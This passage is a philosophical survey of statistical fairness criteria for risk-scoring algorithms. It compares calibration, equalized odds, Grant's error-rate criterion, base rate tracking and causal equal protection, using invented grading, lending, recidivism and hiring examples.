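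Souverain and Égré (2024), in *Fairness Interventions in Classification*, use a similar example against Long. In each of their two groups, 1 of the 4 students who deserve a high grade gets one, as does one in six of those who don't. But the groups have 28 and 40 students, so a high grade is correct one time in five in the smaller group and one time in seven in the larger. Souverain and Égré do not find this unfair, and they conclude that fairness does not require positive classifications to be equally reliable in each group. This is a good reply to Long's use of the 80% figure, but it is less effective against his case for calibration, which concerns scores rather than classifications.

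They also claim, mistakenly, that requiring both high and low grades to be equally reliable across groups amounts to requiring equalized odds. In the repaired version of Long's example, 80% of As and 80% of Bs are correct in both sections, but the false positive rates are 7% and 47%.

### When calibration requires profiling

Grant accepts that his criterion normally conflicts with calibration when base rates differ, for both dispositional and categorical qualifications. But he points out that calibration can require racial profiling. If race is evidence of a person's objective chance of reoffending, and the other available evidence does not already capture what race indicates, then calibrated scores have to take race into account.

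Another invented grading case shows how this can happen. The sections have the same true A and B papers as before. Half the papers of each kind are easy to grade, and the teacher gets them all right. The rest look alike, whether they deserve an A or a B. Of these unclear papers, 5 of 15 are true Bs in section 1 and 10 of 15 in section 2. A calibrated score for an unclear paper is therefore 1/3 in section 1 and 2/3 in section 2. With a threshold of 0.5 for a B, the results depend on whether the teacher takes the section into account.

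| | Calibrated scores | Same score for every unclear paper |
|---|---|---|
| Grade for an unclear paper | A in section 1, B in section 2 | B in both sections |
| True A papers that get a B | 0 of 20 and 5 of 10 | 10 of 20 and 5 of 10 |
| True B papers that get an A | 5 of 10 and 0 of 20 | 0 of 10 and 0 of 20 |
| Total mistakes | 10 | 15 |

If Filbert's paper deserves an A but is one of the unclear ones, calibrated grading gives him a B that he would not have received in section 1. He therefore has an excellent reason to prefer section 1. Long could say that this reason comes from the teacher's use of the section, not from the false positive rate, but calibration requires the teacher to use the section. Ignoring the section satisfies Grant's criterion, but it leads to five more mistakes and gives Bs to papers in section 1 that are probably As. Long would object that the teacher is then in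 effect applying different thresholds to the two sections.

Profiling does not always harm a disadvantaged group, however. Purves and Davis (2023), in *Should Algorithms That Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?*, imagine two defendants, one black and one white, each with two convictions for drug possession. The risk tool adds two points per conviction for white defendants but only one for black defendants, because police target black people for drug arrests. Each defendant has six points from other factors, and the high-risk label starts at ten. The white defendant scores ten and gets the label, while the black defendant scores eight and does not.

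Purves and Davis compare separate scoring with using the same scores but a different threshold for each race. A higher threshold for black defendants puts every white defendant at a comparative disadvantage from the start. Separate scoring can in principle benefit both groups by making the scores more accurate, although some individuals will do worse. Purves and Davis leave open whether this difference affects what is permissible. Their comparison still weakens Grant's point about profiling, because equalizing error rates can also require officials to take race into account, and different thresholds may be harder to justify than separate scoring.

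### What Grant leaves unanswered

Grant's stronger reply to Long is his claim that social disadvantage produces misleading evidence. Suppose the students in section 2 are the first in their families to attend university, and their good papers often lack a polish that the rubric rewards. A student in this group who deserves an A could reasonably wish for a different background, since a paper of the same quality would then have been easier to recognize. Long's first premise is false in this case, even if the teacher knows nothing about anyone's background. Moving Filbert to another room would not change his paper, but a different upbringing might have changed how it looked.

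Long can account for some misleading evidence. He suggests that COMPAS scores, which predict arrests, may be miscalibrated as a measure of reoffending. But misleading evidence can also cause a tool to overestimate the risk of some poor defendants and underestimate the risk of others while the group's scores remain calibrated, because the errors can cancel out. If no better evidence is available, Long has no objection to the procedure itself, whereas Grant can still say that it is unfair to the low-risk defendants it misjudges.

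Grant's revised criterion answers one part of Long's case, the point that unequal error rates may only reflect unequal base rates. A court that knew each defendant's exact chance of reoffending would make no errors on Grant's measure, however much the base rates differed. Grant also need not reject Long's view that thresholds can vary with how much harm errors do, because he sets aside the question of what determines the right threshold. If detention is worse for one group, the right threshold for detaining its members might be higher, and the revised criterion would count errors against that threshold.

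Grant thinks he could answer further objections from Long and others, but he does not list them and leaves them for another occasion. The change of criterion does not resolve Filbert's case, because his paper is misclassified either way. It would resolve the cash example if officials could observe everyone's chance of rearrest, since they could then give money to exactly the right people. With ordinary evidence they will make mistakes, and equalizing their error rates may still require them to refuse a black defendant money that they would give to a white defendant with the same score.

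## Eva's rival criterion and later responses to the dispute

Benjamin Eva proposed a new statistical criterion in *Algorithmic Fairness and Base Rate Tracking* (2022). Hedden's coin example does not rule it out, just as it does not rule out calibration. Grant argued against Eva's criterion in his defense of equalized odds. Most of the later contributions discussed here respond to Hedden and Long rather than Grant, but several of their arguments also apply to equalized odds.

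### Base rate tracking

Base rate tracking requires the difference between two groups' average risk scores to equal the difference between their base rates. If 30% of one group and 20% of another will default on a loan, the first group's average score should be 0.1 higher. In *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, Eva (2024) traces the criterion to the idea that an algorithm may treat people differently only if relevant and proportional differences between them justify it. Hedden's algorithm satisfies the criterion because the base rate is 50% and the average score is 0.5 in both rooms.

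Eva's lending example involves an algorithm that relies on applicants' zip codes. This version uses invented figures.

| | White applicants (100) | Black applicants (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Zip code with a 10% default rate; score 0.1 | 80 | 20 |
| Zip code with a 20% default rate; score 0.6 | 20 | 80 |
| Base rate of default | 12% | 18% |
| Average score | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Within each zip code, black and white applicants default at the same rate, so applicants with the same score default at the same rate regardless of race. The scores therefore satisfy the weaker form of calibration, which does not require them to match the default rates. But the two groups' average scores differ by 30 percentage points, while their base rates differ by only 6. Eva considers such predictions unfair in themselves. He concedes that we could blame the use of zip codes instead, since past injustice may explain why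 they correlate with race and default, but he thinks we should be able to detect the unfairness from the statistics alone.

Grant discusses Eva's lending example, then describes a situation that violates base rate tracking but strikes him as perfectly fair. He concludes that procedural fairness does not require it. To illustrate the disagreement with the invented lender, suppose the default rate in each zip code is also every resident's objective chance of defaulting, and anyone with a chance below 50% is qualified for a loan. All 200 applicants are then qualified. If the lender refuses everyone with a score above 0.5, it wrongly turns away 20% of the white applicants and 80% of the black applicants, so Grant's criterion already explains the unfairness. If the lender refuses only people with scores above 0.7, everyone gets a loan and nobody is misjudged on Grant's measure, but the scores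 still violate base rate tracking.

Eva could say that his criterion concerns the fairness of predictions, while Grant's concerns the fairness of procedures. Grant anticipates this reply and answers that he sees neither kind of unfairness in his example. Eva still separates the two, suggesting, for example, that an algorithm might fairly give a disadvantaged group higher risk scores while officials use those scores in a way that favors the group. Grant's objection seems right about a lender whose inflated scores affect no one. But another lender could adopt the same scores with a lower threshold, so a violation of base rate tracking is still a useful warning.

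### Another impossibility result

Base rate tracking also conflicts with a version of equalized odds. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) prove in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that an algorithm can satisfy both only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Their version of equalized odds compares average scores, like the conditions Kleinberg and colleagues used.

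The proof is short. Let μ be a group's base rate, a the average score of its actually negative members, and b the average amount by which the scores of its actually positive members fall short of 1. The group's average score is (1 − μ)a + μ(1 − b), so:

average score − base rate = a − μ(a + b)

Base rate tracking requires this quantity to be the same for every group. The theorem's version of equalized odds requires a and b each to be the same for every group. If both requirements hold, μ(a + b) must also be the same for every group. So either the base rates are equal, or a + b is zero, in which case every positive person has a score of 1 and every negative person a score of 0.

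Calibrated scores always satisfy base rate tracking, because each group's average score then equals its base rate. The reverse is not true, since adding 0.1 to every calibrated score would preserve the difference between the groups but ruin the calibration. The theorem is therefore more general than the one Kleinberg and colleagues proved. Eva had suggested that base rate tracking might compare ratios instead of differences, but Stewart and colleagues show that this leads to the same conflict. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, avoid the conflict by weakening calibration in a different way. Their condition, Spanning, follows from calibration and is compatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases.

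Stewart and colleagues do not cite Grant, and their theorem does not apply directly to his criterion, which concerns classifications and measures errors against people's qualifications. Suppose half the members of one group have an 80% chance of reoffending and the other half have a 20% chance. In a second group, a quarter have an 80% chance and the rest 20%. If everyone's score equals their chance, the average scores match the base rates of 50% and 35%, so base rate tracking holds. A court that detains people with scores above 0.5 makes no errors on Grant's measure. Both criteria hold even though the base rates differ and nobody can predict perfectly who will reoffend.

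The conflict returns if we apply base rate tracking to the decisions themselves. If a classification of qualified counts as a score of 1 and unqualified as 0, and μ is the share of a group that is qualified, then a and b are Grant's two error rates. Suppose 50% of one group and 30% of another are qualified, and the procedure misclassifies 20% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified people in each. It will classify 50% of the first group and 38% of the second as qualified, so a real difference of 20 percentage points appears as 12. Grant can accept this result because he rejects base rate tracking. But whenever the groups differ, a fallible procedure that meets his criterion will misrepresent by how much.

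### Different kinds of prediction

Viganò and colleagues also reply to Hedden in *People are not coins*, published a year before Grant's article. They think it matters morally that Hedden's algorithm reads each person's chance directly, while most data science infers it from data about similar people. A criterion might therefore be necessary for fairness when a prediction relies on other people's data, even if it is not when the prediction relies only on the person's own data.

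Grant, by contrast, applies one criterion to both kinds of prediction and says that Hedden's algorithm satisfies it. If Viganò and colleagues are right, even standard equalized odds might still be a requirement for tools like COMPAS. But their distinction shows only that this is possible, and a defender would still have to explain why fairness requires equal error rates when we judge people by what others have done. The distinction also doesn't answer Hedden's version with ordinary features, where the algorithm could learn from other people's behavior before anyone is assigned to a room. Anyone who thinks that algorithm is fair to both rooms has a counterexample to equalized odds even for predictions based on what others have done.

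### From error rates to individual risks

*Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* accepts Hedden's and Long's judgments about their examples and does not cite Grant. It looks for a principle that explains why their examples seem fair but still condemns procedures that treat people worse because of their race.

Equal error rates can hide unequal treatment. Suppose jurors convict black defendants on moderate evidence but white defendants only on strong evidence, and biased prosecutors bring many weak cases against black people. Of 100 innocent white defendants, ten face strong evidence. Of 100 innocent black defendants, four face strong evidence, six moderate evidence and the rest weak evidence. The jurors wrongly convict ten people in each group, but the six black defendants facing moderate evidence would have gone free if they had been white.

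Guilt is a categorical qualification, so the rates of false conviction are equal on Grant's measure too. Grant claims only that fairness requires his criterion, not that meeting it is enough, so this does not refute him. But it suggests that an individual's complaint of unfair treatment can depend on something group rates do not capture.

The article proposes causal equal protection, the principle that nobody should face a greater risk of misclassification *because* they have a protected characteristic such as race. To apply it, we ask whether the probability of the mistake would have changed if the characteristic had been different. We let everything the characteristic causes change with it and keep everything else fixed.

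Suppose a tool predicts crime from income, and employers discriminate against a minority. A low-income member of the minority who is wrongly labeled dangerous would probably have earned more without the discrimination that comes with minority status, and so would have been less likely to get the label. The tool therefore violates the principle even though it never uses minority status. It would still violate the principle if members of the group earned less because they chose a different way of life, since the principle concerns who bears the risk of error, regardless of whether an injustice produced it.

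Causal equal protection and Grant's criterion give different results in a case the article adapts from Fabian Beigang. A tool labels everyone under 30 dangerous in a country where immigration has made the Muslim population younger than the Christian one. If 60% of the low-risk Muslims and 30% of the low-risk Christians are under 30, the tool mislabels low-risk Muslims twice as often, which violates Grant's criterion. But being Muslim does not cause anyone to be young, so the tool does not violate causal equal protection with respect to religion.

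This case is harder for Grant than the rooms because religion matters socially, so he cannot dismiss it as an artificial grouping. If the Christians were younger in another country, he would have to say that the same tool was unfair to Muslims in one country and to Christians in the other. The article calls this sort of reversal odd. Grant could reply that fairness depends on both how a tool works and where officials use it, which is not unreasonable for a rule that burdens different minorities in different countries.

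The two approaches are closer when disadvantage creates misleading evidence. In the article's example, police would find a matching bullet in the homes of 90% of guilty suspects, 3% of innocent white suspects and 9% of innocent black suspects, because black suspects more often live in violent neighborhoods and own guns. Finding one multiplies the odds of guilt by 30 (90/3) for a white suspect but only by 10 (90/9) for a black suspect. A court that gives the bullet the same weight in both cases exposes innocent black suspects to a greater risk of conviction. The remedy is to give the evidence less weight against black suspects, which requires taking race into account.

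The bullet is diagnostic evidence because the crime helps explain its presence. Low income is predictive evidence because it may contribute to a later crime. According to *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*, courts can correct diagnostic evidence for the effects of prejudice without losing what it reveals about the crime. The article tentatively contrasts this with income, whose influence on crime makes it both useful and unfair as evidence, so officials must give up some accuracy to equalize the risks. If this contrast is right, causal equal protection is a demanding standard for tools like COMPAS, which rely on people's social circumstances to predict what they will do.

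Another difference is that Grant takes the probability of error to be an objective chance, whereas in the article it is the probability that well-informed designers of the system would assign, given the best information they could reasonably have. In the earlier example of defendants with ordinary features, the algorithm wrongly recommended detention for one of eight low-chance defendants in room A and three of eight in room B. Designers who knew how the algorithm worked, but not who would end up in which room, would put the risk of error at 4/16, or 25%, for a low-chance defendant in either room.

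The designers' perspective gives the more plausible answer about the rooms. But suppose a questionnaire systematically misreads the answers of one ethnic group, and nobody could reasonably have discovered this. The designers would have assigned everyone the same risk, so the questionnaire was fair given what they knew. If the flaw were later discovered, it would be more natural to say that the questionnaire had been unfair all along, as Grant's view implies.

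### The reference class problem

Lily Hu's *Does calibration mean what they say it means* extends the objection to calibration to all these group comparisons. Everyone belongs to many groups, and the evidence can support different probabilities depending on which group we use.

In Hu's example, an algorithm gives a score of 8 to people in eight groups of equal size. The table shows the share of each group that has the predicted outcome.

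| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

A score of 8 corresponds to an 80% chance of the outcome for both races, both ages, and combinations of the two, such as black 20-year-olds. But the figure is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily, a white 20-year-old woman, has a score of 8. Her probability of the outcome is 80% given only her race or only her age, 67.5% given only her sex, and 70% given all three. Calibration by race does not show which of these probabilities is right.

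This is the reference class problem, a long-standing difficulty in probability theory. We could use calibration to interpret each score only if the groups used to check it included the right reference class for every person, which Hu thinks is very unlikely. If we had a general method for finding the right class, we could look up each person's probability directly and would not need calibration to interpret the scores.

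A defender could make the weaker claim that scores mean the same thing for groups on average. Hu replies that this is little comfort to the individuals being scored. Base rate tracking has the same problem. Even if black and white applicants default at similar rates, a particular black applicant and a particular white applicant may not be similar risks.

Hu mentions Grant only in a footnote, as a defender of a criterion that other philosophers have downgraded, but the article's argument also applies to his criterion. Suppose a court wrongly detains 30% of low-risk black men, 10% of low-risk black women, 10% of low-risk white men and 30% of low-risk white women, and the four groups are the same size. The rate is then 20% for each race and for each sex. For low-risk defendants, Grant's criterion holds for both race and sex, yet a low-risk black man is three times as likely to be wrongly detained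 as a low-risk white man.

Grant can partly answer this because he relies on objective chances, so he can say that each person has some real chance of being misjudged, whatever group we put them in. But his criterion equalizes the averages of those chances, and individual chances can still be unequal when the averages are equal. He could add combinations such as black men to the list of relevant groups, but a similar pattern could arise within those combinations.

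Stewart (2024), in *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness*, examines what happens if a criterion must hold for every possible group. Calibration then requires perfect prediction. Equalized odds, in the version that compares average scores, requires everyone who is positive to get the same score, and likewise everyone who is negative. This treats like cases alike, but as Stewart points out, an algorithm that gives everybody the same score also satisfies the criterion. Stewart also argues against considering only the usual protected groups, since a serious bias against rural people would matter even if discrimination rules did not mention them. The article cites Grant in a single sentence, as defending a version of equalized odds, but its results make it more pressing for him to explain which groups count and why.

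Hu also thinks philosophers have relied too much on simplified examples. The only groups in Hedden's example are rooms, and the only groups in Long's are class sections, so the reference class problem cannot arise. Eva's argument that calibration is unnecessary for fairness uses a slightly richer example, in which an algorithm gives drivers a risk score of 5% if they have good credit and 10% if they have bad credit. Among old drivers, the accident rate is 2.5% for those with good credit and 5% for those with bad credit. Among young drivers, it is 3.75% regardless of credit. A score of 5% therefore corresponds to different accident rates for young and old drivers, but Eva considers the algorithm fair because neither age group does worse overall.

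Hu disagrees, because the algorithm divides young drivers by a feature that has nothing to do with their risk. She suspects that readers accept the algorithm only because the example contains no better information, which a real insurer would have. She adds that philosophers often test different ideas of fairness against one another's examples. Eva asks about fairness to groups, Hedden about fairness to individuals in virtue of their group membership, and Long about procedural fairness. Hu uses simplified examples herself and doesn't want to abandon them. Her warning also applies to Grant, since a judgment about 40 people with labeled coins may not hold for defendants with long and ambiguous records.

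### Evidence of unfairness and a test from hiring

Fleisher's *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* argues that the criteria are neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness, and that we should treat violations of them as evidence of unfairness. The strength of this evidence depends on what else we know. In Hedden's coin example, the labels fully explain the unequal error rates, so the inequality is no reason for suspicion. With COMPAS, the inequality is a reason to ask whether the questionnaire wrongly counts poverty as a sign of danger.

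Grant holds that violating his criterion is itself unfair, not just a sign of unfairness. In practice, the difference may be small. Nobody can observe a defendant's objective chance of reoffending, so an official who accepted this view would have to use rearrests, calibration tests and knowledge of how the tool works to estimate the error rates in Grant's criterion. The official would then be using the standard criteria as evidence, much as Fleisher recommends.

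Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen challenges calibration by comparing algorithms with ordinary hiring. In *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, he raises the possibility that neither calibration nor equal error rates define algorithmic fairness. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* describes a job market in which past sexism has left men more likely than women to be qualified for certain jobs. A judgment that an applicant is qualified then means something different for a man than for a woman, because the man is more likely to be qualified.

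A hypothetical example shows why this is awkward for calibration. Suppose 60% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants are qualified and, for both sexes, a certain résumé is three times as common among qualified applicants as among unqualified ones. The probability that someone with this résumé is qualified is about 82% for a man and 67% for a woman. An employer who used calibrated scores and a threshold of 75% would interview the man and reject the woman with the same résumé. Most people would call that sex discrimination, and researchers test for this pattern by sending employers matched applications.

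An employer who ignored sex would satisfy Grant's criterion, because qualified men would be as likely as qualified women to get an interview, and unqualified men as likely as unqualified women. The hiring case therefore supports Grant's complaint that calibration can require profiling. A defender of calibration could reply that the scores are fair but that the employer should not act on them, because that would prolong the effects of past discrimination. That reply is easier for Hedden to make, since his argument is about predictions, than for Long, whose argument is about decisions.
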